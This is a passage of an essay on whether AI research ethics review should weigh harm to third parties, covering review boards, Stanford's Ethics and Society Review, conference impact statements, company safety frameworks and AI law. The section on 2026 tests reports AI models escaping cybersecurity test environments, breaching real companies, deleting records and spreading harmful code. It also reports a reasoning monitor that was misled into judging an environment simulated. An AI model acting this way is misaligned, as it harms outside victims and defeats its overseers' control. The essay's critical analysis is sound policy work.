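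Two years later, the speakers at OHRP's workshop agreed more about the problem than about what boards should do. Jessica Vitak, a professor at the University of Maryland, observed that AI applications generally fall outside the narrow definition of human subjects research, and that boards are poorly prepared to understand the harm these applications may do. Silverman thought boards certainly had a role but could not manage alone. Michael Pencina, the chief data scientist at Duke Health, wanted boards to go beyond their usual role and talk to developers, but would still define their authority by the risks and benefits to individuals. Eric Mah of the University of California, San Diego, worried about mission creep in boards that already have too much to do.

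Kevin McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that surprisingly few of the AI projects that do involve participants go to a review board, so a wider definition would achieve little if researchers did not know that the existing one applied to them. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked for guidance on which projects boards should review. *OHRP Workshop Highlights Artificial Intelligence Uses, Concerns in Human Research* (2024), an account by the law firm Mintz, reports that the panellists reached no consensus on what to do next.

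Some institutions have gone further on their own. In August 2025 the University of Washington changed its reading of "human subject" so that its board would review some medical AI research on de-identified data, because someone could re-identify the patients. The guidance applies to research led by the medical school's investigators that recruits the university's patients or uses its medical data. It divides the development of an AI system into discovery, translation and deployment, which the board reviews one at a time, and only deployment may affect anyone's care.

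The guidance is mostly about risks to subjects, but one part could also cover other people. Under justice, the board checks whether researchers have done enough about bias to keep AI-driven decisions from unfairly excluding or disproportionately affecting underrepresented populations. The matching federal criterion concerns only the fair selection of subjects. A board member could use the guidance's broader wording to ask about future patients, though the guidance does not explain how that would fit with the long-range effects clause. The guidance would not apply to a tenant-screening project, because it covers only medical research.

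Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* reports a growing view among some researchers and bioethicists that the clause unnecessarily restricts boards' moral responsibilities. It also encourages OHRP and other agencies to issue guidance on AI. As of June 2026, the Common Rule's definitions, exemptions and approval criteria still did not mention AI.

### The Reddit experiment

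An ethics committee's authority over a project does not guarantee protection either. In 2025 the public learned that researchers at the University of Zurich had tested whether AI could change people's minds in real online arguments. The people affected were participants, and an ethics committee had examined the plan beforehand. The researchers ran the experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

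Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that AI had written them. Some were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another model first used the earlier posts of the person who had started the discussion to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often the person who had started the discussion credited a comment with changing their view.

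The people who received these replies would be participants under the Common Rule's definition. Although their posts were public, the researchers communicated with them and studied how they responded. The exemption for harmless tasks would not have applied, because it excludes deception unless people have agreed in advance that researchers may mislead them. Members who only read the comments were closer to bystanders, because they could have believed a false story about a rape without supplying any data.

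The Zurich committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its members learned of the experiment only in April 2025, when the moderators told them. The moderators complained that the researchers had begun tailoring arguments to individuals without going back to the committee.

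The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review. It did not try to block publication, but the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The reaction resembled the anger over a study published in 2014, in which Facebook and Cornell researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people without their knowledge. A year before the Zurich case became public, Gray had warned in an essay that many AI tools involve similar experiments on people who have not agreed to them.

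A US board with authority over the Zurich study could have refused to approve it. Zurich's committee recognised the main problems a year before the participants heard about them, but it could only advise.

### AI tests that reached outsiders in 2026

AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems to learn which safeguards a model needs before release. The tests normally take place in a closed practice environment. Because the tests are run on a model, they have no participants in the Common Rule's sense, and a private company usually doesn't need a review board's approval to run them. In 2026, several tests affected people and organisations that were not involved in them.

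On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the two disclosures raised questions about how AI developers secure their tests.

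The victims had no part in the tests. In one exercise, a model obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Anthropic later reported, in September, that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so the harm extended to the company's users. In another test, a model published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used the access it gained to enter that company's database. A third model broke into an unrelated company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

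Anthropic found these three cases on July 24 and began notifying the organisations on July 27, although the earliest case dated from April. At first it could reach only two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of another model had broken into outside systems. It had notified all the affected parties by the September report, but some had gone months without a chance to check for damage or change their passwords.

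No earlier review seems to have prepared for this danger. Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises both believed the environment was closed, and neither had checked every route to the internet or monitored the runs as they happened. Anthropic's pre-release checks on the models' behaviour had not indicated misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that contained signs of both reality and simulation and could not be solved within the permitted limits. In July it described the incidents mainly as operational failures. By September it also blamed the models, which had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It has since hired METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate, and set requirements for partners that run such tests.

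After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Another set, which examines a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the harmful software in the public library because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

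The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a different kind of incident on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, without the model's usual safeguards against hacking. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

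The harm in all these cases came from running the tests, so the long-range effects clause would not have prevented a board from considering it. The tests fell outside board review because they did not involve human subjects as the rules define them and, in Anthropic's case, because they were privately funded. Neither reason suggests that the danger was hard to foresee. The British test was planned with an internet connection, so a reviewer could have asked beforehand whom the model might contact and how the institute would stop it. In Anthropic's tests, a reviewer could have asked who had confirmed that the model could not reach the internet.

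## Reviews set up to weigh AI's effects on society

In 2020 Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to consider harms that its research ethics board does not. Elisa Hurley cited the ESR when asking whether the long-range effects clause should be removed. Its founders explain in *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) that Stanford's board treated research on an algorithm as outside its rules, so most AI projects went ahead without the board's review.

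The founders wanted every researcher to take part, including those with no interest in ethics. Voluntary checklists and advice sessions mostly reach people who already care, and conference reviewers see a paper only after the research is done. The founders borrowed from a review that Microsoft Research had run since 2013, which considered harm to communities. A university has less control than a company over what its researchers study, but it does have some control over their funding. The founders therefore made an agreement with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gives grants across the university, that HAI would not release a grant until the researchers had completed the review.

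### What applicants have to write

Each applicant submits a statement of about one page with the grant proposal. The founders told the first applicants to consider society as a whole, vulnerable groups within it, and countries that the research was not aimed at but might affect. A later set of instructions, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggests three steps for each risk. First, the researchers describe what could go wrong once a company sells the technology or a government bases a policy on the study. Next, they state a principle that anyone in their field should follow to reduce the risk. Finally, they explain how they will apply that principle in this project.

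If the team building the tenant-screening model applied for one of these grants, it would have to write about the 2 million applicants whom the ethics board leaves out. It might name the risk that the model will reject people who could have paid the rent. Its principle might be that nobody should release a screening model without comparing its mistakes with those of the method it replaces. The team could then promise to make that comparison and publish the results for different groups of applicants. If it kept the promise, it might discover the extra 1 percent of wrongful rejections before any letting agent used the model.

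The founders started requiring safeguards because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely. A reviewer can do little with such arguments, but can follow up on a promise to run a particular test.

Harm to bystanders while research is under way could escape both reviews. According to the instructions, the ethics board handles risks to participants during the research, and the ESR handles risks to society after the research is complete. The companies that AI models broke into during tests in 2026 were bystanders harmed in this way. The ESR panel could still raise such a danger, since the instructions exclude only risks to participants, but an applicant who took the division literally would not mention it.

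### The panel and the exchange

HAI first judges proposals on academic merit and sends a faculty panel only those it would like to fund. At least two panel members then read each proposal and its statement. One knows the field and another brings a different perspective, so a medical project might go to a doctor and a historian. Each reader writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the ratings, which the chairs use to choose which projects the whole panel should discuss.

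After that meeting, the panel recommends some projects for funding immediately and asks the other teams to reply. The first comments are anonymous so that professors can criticise a colleague's project without damaging the relationship. The chairs handle the correspondence after that. If written replies don't resolve the disagreement, the two sides can meet. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. As a last resort, the panel can recommend against a grant, but HAI makes the final decision.

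One of the first large proposals was to build AI tutors and try them out online and in schools. The panel asked what would stop schools from replacing teachers with the tutors, and whether the data would include students from different backgrounds. It also pointed out that if the researchers rewarded the software for keeping students engaged over the long term, it might learn to concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The panel accepted the researchers' commitments to design the tutors on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, test them with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity throughout.

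Another team proposed a sensor to measure stress at work. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers or repressive governments might use it for surveillance, but at first they promised only to take privacy seriously. After meeting one of the chairs, they explained how they would protect the data, but not how they would address, early in the research, risks that would arise once a company sold the sensor. They eventually promised to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel decided that this promise and its conversations with the team were appropriate to the level of risk.

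A promise that a tutoring system will depend on a teacher is stronger than a promise of privacy protections, because anyone can check whether the system depends on a teacher. A manufacturer can leave out privacy protections even if a scientific paper discusses them.

In a third case, the panel had doubts but let the project through without a reply from the team. The team wanted to build models for analysing remote-sensing data in sustainability work, and acknowledged that authoritarian states might use them for mass surveillance. It argued that the project would add little to the danger because such states could already build their own models. The panel pointed out that naming a possible misuse does not prevent it, and that the team was assuming malicious users would find other data more attractive. It suggested finding out how people in each area were already under surveillance, but did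 not require the team to do so.

### The first evaluation

In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams to respond to its comments, and three of those ten had to respond more than once. The panel eventually supported every project.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues that came up in the 35 seed projects. These were the most common:

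| Issue | Projects where researchers raised it | Projects where the panel raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups missing from the data or the intended users | 18 | 6 |
| Risks to participants, which belong to the ethics board | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Deliberate misuse | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

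The panel's column counts only issues that the researchers had not already raised, so a low number may mean that the researchers had raised the issue themselves. Panellists raised at least one new issue on 26 of the 35 projects, but Bernstein and colleagues recorded specific suggestions for reducing a risk on only six.

The team then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and researchers from 23 projects replied. All of them were willing to submit future projects to the review, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their research. These figures are imprecise because so few researchers replied. *Ethics and society review*, the version of the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 87 to 100 percent for the first figure and 37 to 77 percent for the second.

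The 100 percent figure also overstates people's enthusiasm, because it includes those who would go through the review again only if they had to. Among people the panel had not asked to respond, 37 percent gave that answer. Everyone who had been through an exchange with the panel said they would go through the review again voluntarily.

Interviews with 16 researchers from 15 of the projects clarify what "influence" meant. Four named a specific change they had made. One engineering team, which had planned to study well-being in buildings, was thinking of making privacy its main research question. Six others expected the review to affect their work but had barely started. Five thought it had changed nothing, and the last said it might have changed something if the panel's concerns had not been about data the team had already collected.

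These results show that many researchers found the review tolerable and that it changed some plans, but not that it made anyone outside the projects safer. The team had no comparison group and did not know what the researchers would have done without the panel. A few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, and a third of the projects did not reply. Respondents had just received money from the programme that required the review, so they had a reason to speak well of it, although the team had outside researchers conduct the interviews. The survey left out the six large grants, where the panel had been most active.

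The review may also have had a different benefit, since 73 percent of respondents agreed that it had made public criticism of their project less likely. Avoiding criticism and avoiding harm often require the same precautions, but a team can also protect its reputation by writing carefully about a danger it has done little to reduce.

#### The power to refuse

Most survey respondents thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, and none disagreed more than slightly. Opinions in the interviews were more mixed. Some engineers feared that the panel would block research on important questions because of harms that might never happen. A medical researcher was unsure how much authority the ESR should have, because an ethics board that approves a series of harmful experiments will be in serious trouble, but the ESR would face no such consequences.

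The founders answer worries about academic freedom by saying that researchers can pursue a project with money from elsewhere. This is a fair reply to a professor who fears censorship, but the same option lets a team with a dangerous project and another funder avoid the review.

The panel's membership is another weakness. Its founders acknowledged in 2021 that they had not yet included people from the communities that research might affect. Biosafety committees must include outsiders, but Stanford's professors decided among themselves whether people such as teachers or office workers were adequately protected.

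### Later lessons and the scheme today

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers. Stanford HAI (2024) described the lessons in advice to the US National Science Foundation. The panel's records now showed bias as a risk in 80 percent of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent, worsening inequality in 60 percent, loss of privacy in 45 percent, and the exclusion of affected communities from the design in 26 percent.

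The organisers found it more useful to ask about the setting in which people would use a technology than about the technology alone. Discussion of a tool to diagnose certain cancers turned to insurers, which might use its results to deny claims. A reviewer who looked only at the tool's accuracy would probably have missed this risk, because a more accurate diagnosis could make it easier for an insurer to deny a claim.

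They had also learned to give researchers more help with the statement. In the first year, interviewees complained of facing a blank page, and one said it was very difficult to "poke holes in your own story". The later template includes common risks and examples of safeguards. It seems to have helped a team that wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. The researchers read the examples and realised that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They promised to state its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The team then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the panel, which began developing its own guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

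Examples can also narrow people's thinking, since an applicant may consider only the listed risks. *Looking before we leap* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on widening ethics review for AI, describes another way to train people. The British research institute and its partners wrote six mock research proposals for students, researchers and ethics committees to discuss. Experts at a workshop found such cases useful for learning about common problems.

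Review takes time and expertise. HAI recommended that the National Science Foundation add one or two people to its existing panels, which might take less time than building a separate process. HAI also pointed out that the foundation already requires applicants to describe how their work could benefit society. Asking how the same work could harm society would be a small addition, and it would keep the foundation's grant reviews from counting the value of knowledge but not its harm, as the Common Rule does.

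The Stanford review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due that August, required applicants to include a one-page ESR statement and listed the panel's recommendations among the criteria for choosing winners. HAI expected to award about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. Recipients must submit a final report on their findings, impact, future plans and publications, but the call does not say the report must cover the safeguards they promised. In 2021 the founders had planned to check on those promises each year, and without such a check, nobody can say how many teams kept them.

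### Impact statements at conferences

In AI, conferences matter more than journals, and a paper at a leading one can make a young researcher's career. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began the best-known attempt to use that influence in 2020, the same year Stanford's review began. It required everyone submitting a paper to discuss its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both good and bad. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics experts to examine.

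The rules for impact statements were confusing from the start. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) note in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but might reject one on ethical grounds. An author who candidly described a serious danger could not be sure whether this would help or hurt the paper's chances.

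Most authors wrote little. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that they averaged 169 words. About 10 percent of authors in effect declined to write one, usually by saying that the question did not apply, as the rules allowed. The share was 25 percent for papers on theory and 1 percent for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. At least one team treated the requirement as more than a formality. OpenAI's paper introducing its language model GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words.

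Positive words were more common than negative ones, which Ashurst and colleagues take as a sign that authors preferred to talk about benefits. Word counts are a crude measure, but Nanayakkara and colleagues saw the same tendency when they read 300 randomly chosen statements. Some authors mentioned only benefits, and one team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others described the benefits at length and ended with a brief warning that someone might misuse the method.

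Efficiency was the most common topic, appearing in 30 percent of the 300 statements, and authors usually treated it as a good thing without saying for whom. Bias came up in 24 percent, privacy in 19 percent and the environment in 10 percent. Effects on employment came up in only 6 percent, which is surprisingly few for a field whose products can take over people's work, though many of the papers were far from any practical use.

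In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that included a question about whether the paper discussed possible negative effects on society. Its organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The 2026 rules keep the checklist, make it compulsory and tell authors to consider possible harm, but let them discuss it anywhere in the paper (NeurIPS, 2026). The 2020 statement did not count towards the page limit, whereas a discussion in the main text now takes up space that could be used for technical results.

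The conference also has a code of ethics, which covers discrimination, surveillance, fraud, physical safety, environmental harm and threats to human rights. It does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. The code's specific areas of concern for society do not include job loss.

Reviewers can still flag a paper that may violate the code. Ethics reviewers then comment on it but cannot reject it, though the conference's programme chairs can in extreme cases. Ethics reviewers have little time for this work. Under the NeurIPS (2026) call for volunteers, each would review up to five papers, with a main review period of two weeks in July.

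A checklist at least makes every author answer the question, but *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that the NeurIPS checklist is long and tedious and makes ethics look like bureaucracy. The paper found that researchers in AI music seldom write ethics statements and often write them badly. It recommends having authors submit one with the abstract, a week before the full paper is due. This might produce better statements, but by then it is too late to change most experiments.

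### What happens after a reviewer objects

The best evidence on review at publication comes from another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used these records to see what researchers did after a reviewer raised an ethical concern. They found 2,498 flagged papers from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the team traced 446 to a later public version.

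The team compared each pair of papers, looking for changes related to the reviewer's concern. It found none in 217 cases. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a passage about limitations. Only 76 papers, or 17 percent, showed a change in the research methods or in procedures such as consent and access to data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors could hope that the next conference's reviewers wouldn't notice it. One of the three authors who agreed to be interviewed described reviews as "mostly to filter out papers".

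The 17 percent figure may understate the effect of review. The sample would not include researchers who abandoned a project because of a reviewer's objection, or those who changed a paper that ICLR then accepted. Some of the objections were probably mistaken, and ignoring a mistaken objection does no harm. But reviewers may not have caused every change in methods, since researchers also revise their work for other reasons.

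This 17 percent and the 58 percent at Stanford measure different things, so they don't show that early review works three times as well. At Stanford, researchers reported whether they felt any influence, while Nishi and colleagues looked for visible changes in the work. Comparing the Stanford teams' published papers with their original promises might give a figure much lower than 58 percent.

There is still good reason to expect more from early review. Before the work starts, the tenant-screening team can easily choose different data. By the time it submits a paper, it has collected the records, paid the raters and trained the model, so a reviewer who objects to the data is asking it to start again. Even at Stanford, the panel's review came too late for the team that had already collected its data.

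Early reviewers know less, however, because they have to judge a plan, and a model's most worrying feature may appear only in testing. A conference reviewer can see the actual error rates. Conferences also reach researchers worldwide, whoever funds their work, whereas Stanford's review covers only applicants to the university's participating grant programmes. Nishi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. Conferences would review a project's ethics at an early stage, and authors who resubmitted a paper would have to disclose earlier objections in confidence.

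Neither approach does much about companies that use their own money and do not publish, and the most powerful AI models come from such companies.

### Company safety frameworks

The largest developers have written their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, calls these "if-then commitments". A company commits in advance to taking certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. By September 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would produce similar ones.

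The frameworks mainly address harm to outsiders, since most victims of an epidemic or a large cyberattack would never have used the model. In this respect they go much further than the Common Rule, but they cover only a few types of extreme harm.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up the improvement of AI itself. It looks for "severe" harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The danger must also be plausible, measurable and new, meaning that people could not already cause it without advanced AI, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

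That last condition excludes most harms that build up slowly. Suppose AI systems put several million people out of work over ten years. The lost wages could easily exceed hundreds of billions of dollars, which might well be large enough to count. But the harm would not be immediate, and a government could respond, for example by paying for retraining. The 20,000 applicants whom the tenant-screening model wrongly rejects would not count either, because their total losses are too small and a landlord can correct each mistake.

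The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and models that might resist human control. It adds harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This is closer to a gradual harm, since a model might influence many people a little at a time, but the framework covers it only if it leads to severe damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, also concentrates on catastrophic risks.

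None of these frameworks makes a model's release depend on how it affects employment or whether it treats some groups unfairly. The companies deal with some of these problems in other ways, such as rules for users and tests for bias. One reason to keep them separate is that some effects are hard to measure in advance. A test can show whether a model gives useful instructions for making a virus, but no test before release can show how many accountants will lose their jobs, because that depends on employers, competitors and governments. Difficulty of measurement does not explain why the frameworks set no threshold for unfair treatment, though, since a company can test how a model ranks job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

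At all three companies, people inside the company make the decisions. At OpenAI, for example, an internal safety group advises the leadership, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. An independent group may test a model, but the public has no vote. Stanford's panel is not very representative either, but its members do not profit if a project goes ahead.

The companies make most of these decisions shortly before release, when they have a finished model to test. Some rules apply earlier. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest level of danger, and Google DeepMind reviews certain models before using them widely inside the company. But the intrusions of 2026 happened during testing. A framework can require a company to test a model's hacking ability without requiring anyone to check that the model can't reach a real company's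 systems during the test.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines harm more broadly. It places special duties on companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models, which under the Act may pose "systemic risk". This includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that could spread widely as other businesses build on the model. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which only very large projects reach.

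The company must test such a model, including by trying to make it behave badly. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission can fine companies that ignore them. People who have never used the model therefore have some legal protection, although it comes through the company's own assessment and the Commission's supervision.

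In practice the assessment may be narrower than the definition. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which requires them always to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This list is similar to Google DeepMind's. Companies that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination. But the company is the first to judge whether a further risk is serious enough to count.

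The Act has other rules for AI in sensitive areas, such as software that ranks job candidates. These "high-risk" rules deal more directly with discrimination and apply to much smaller systems. They are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

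The Act also exempts most research. It does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into use. A university team could therefore train the tenant-screening model and publish a paper about it without having to assess the harm to applicants under the Act. Lawmakers exempted research because a model in a laboratory normally affects nobody outside it, and because they did not want to burden science.

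The exemption has two limits. First, it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is unclear whether a test that reaches the internet by mistake counts as such testing. Second, a company that sells one of the largest models must assess systemic risks from the model's development as well as from its use.

### Commitments and bills in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. This follows from voluntary commitments they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An outside auditor could make it harder for a company to overlook a danger to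 other people, but only if the auditor has to check for that danger.

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals on advanced AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how early and how firmly the government would act. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

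The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, deals most directly with people outside a project. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see problems before a release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A business whose systems a model broke into during a test could seek compensation from the developer. A person wrongly rejected for a flat by a screening model that worked as its makers intended would have a weaker case, because the rejection would be hard to call an unintended action.

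## The case for and against weighing third-party harm in AI development reviews

None of the American bills is law, so a university or company that reviews its own AI projects still has to decide whose harm to count. The argument for counting people outside the project has five premises:

1. AI development puts risk on people who have not agreed to it.
2. Whoever creates such a risk should have to justify it to someone independent.
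3. Liability law, regulation and the market do not make developers do this early enough.
4. A review during development can foresee enough of the harm to act on it.
5. The benefits of such a review exceed its costs.

Anyone who accepts all five claims should conclude that reviews of AI development ought to weigh harm to third parties. Most of the disagreement is about prediction and cost.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Its staff spend three weeks testing how well the model can hack, using computers connected to the internet, and the company then sells access to 30 million people. Both the tests and the release could harm people who have never used the model. During the tests, it might break into a dental clinic's booking system. After the release, it might help someone make a biological weapon. Rental agents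 might use it to screen tenants and turn away people who would have paid their rent, and translators might lose work.

### Benefits that outsiders receive

It is hard to deny that the company puts these people at risk without their agreement. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that the driver, unlike the head of the company, asks the passengers first.

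But outsiders also benefit from AI. If a doctor uses a model to recognise a rare disease, the patient gains without paying the model's developer anything. A review that counted only harm could stop a project that would leave most outsiders better off. Such a review would make the opposite mistake to the Common Rule, which lets boards count the value of knowledge but not the damage it may do.

The reply is that reviewers should count both gains and losses. The company already has a reason to consider whatever its customers will pay for, so reviewers mainly have to add the effects that don't appear in its accounts. They also have to consider who gains and who loses, because a correct diagnosis for a patient doesn't help a tenant whom the model wrongly rejects.

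For a new technology, nobody may know enough to compare total benefits and harms. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, therefore sets the easier test of whether some social benefit is reasonable to expect. Almost any AI company could pass this test, so it makes sense only alongside the framework's other conditions, such as containing the risks and sharing them fairly.

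At least one developer says it weighs benefits and harms for the whole world. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. But the policy covers only catastrophic risks, and a company that earns money from a release has a reason to rate the benefits highly.

### Justifying a risk to someone independent

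People endanger each other every day without an independent panel's approval. Drivers, for example, don't need it for each trip. A developer also usually understands its model better than an outsider does. But drivers still need a licence and must obey speed limits set by others.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons for having outsiders assess AI models. Thousands of people are willing to do it, far more than any company employs. They are more varied than developers, who often have little in common with the people AI harms most. They can also be free of commercial ties to the company. The second reason matters most for third parties, because a team of well-paid engineers may not consider how a model might treat a tenant with an unusual rental history.

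Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further and accuses governments of letting companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026). Häggström wants developers to show before each release that the risk is small. Both are writing about human extinction. The duty to justify a risk should depend on its size, so their demand would be excessive for a model that sorts holiday photographs.

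In the PRIM&R post, Elisa Hurley bases the duty on public money instead. Hurley argues that taxpayers fund research expecting it to serve the public good, so academic freedom is compatible with asking scientists to take some responsibility for how others use their work. This is a good argument for reviewing a university project, but it doesn't apply to a company that spends its own money. The case for reviewing the company's work has to rest only on the general duty not to injure people.

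### Whether courts and regulators are enough

If the model breaks into the dental clinic's booking system, the clinic can sue. Courts judge negligence by what practice was reasonable, not merely by what was common. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes that voluntary standards for AI safety may therefore already have legal force. A company that ignored them could lose in court even if all its competitors had ignored them too.

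Lawsuits have advantages over review. A court deals with harm that has already happened, so nobody has to predict it, and harmless projects aren't delayed. A company that expects to pay for damage also has a reason to prevent it.

This works less well for much of the harm that AI may cause. The clinic first has to learn about the break-in, and some victims of the 2026 tests had noticed nothing. It then has to show what the company did wrong, which is hard because developers disclose little about their safety practices, as *Catastrophic Liability* also argues. A translator who loses clients to a cheaper service normally has no claim at all. A company also can't pay more than it has, so if it is worth $50 billion, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid a $500 billion disaster than a $50 billion one.

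Moral hazard arises when people take more risk because others will bear the consequences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, identifies this problem in AI, where developers compete while the harm falls on users and the wider community. It concludes that voluntary action is not enough and that vulnerable people have little recourse. Customers can't be relied on to correct this either, since a letting agent who is happy with a tenant-screening model has little reason to ask about the tenants it rejected.

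California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The public can learn from such laws what a company plans to do and what has gone wrong, but this is not the same as having someone examine a project before it hurts anybody.

The federal government has also shown that it can take a model off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company responded by disabling both models for everyone, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, called the order the government's most significant step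 so far to restrict advanced AI. Willison (2026) quotes the company's June 30 announcement that the department had lifted the controls. But the order came days after Anthropic released Fable widely, and the department relied on a law about foreign access rather than one about harm to the public.

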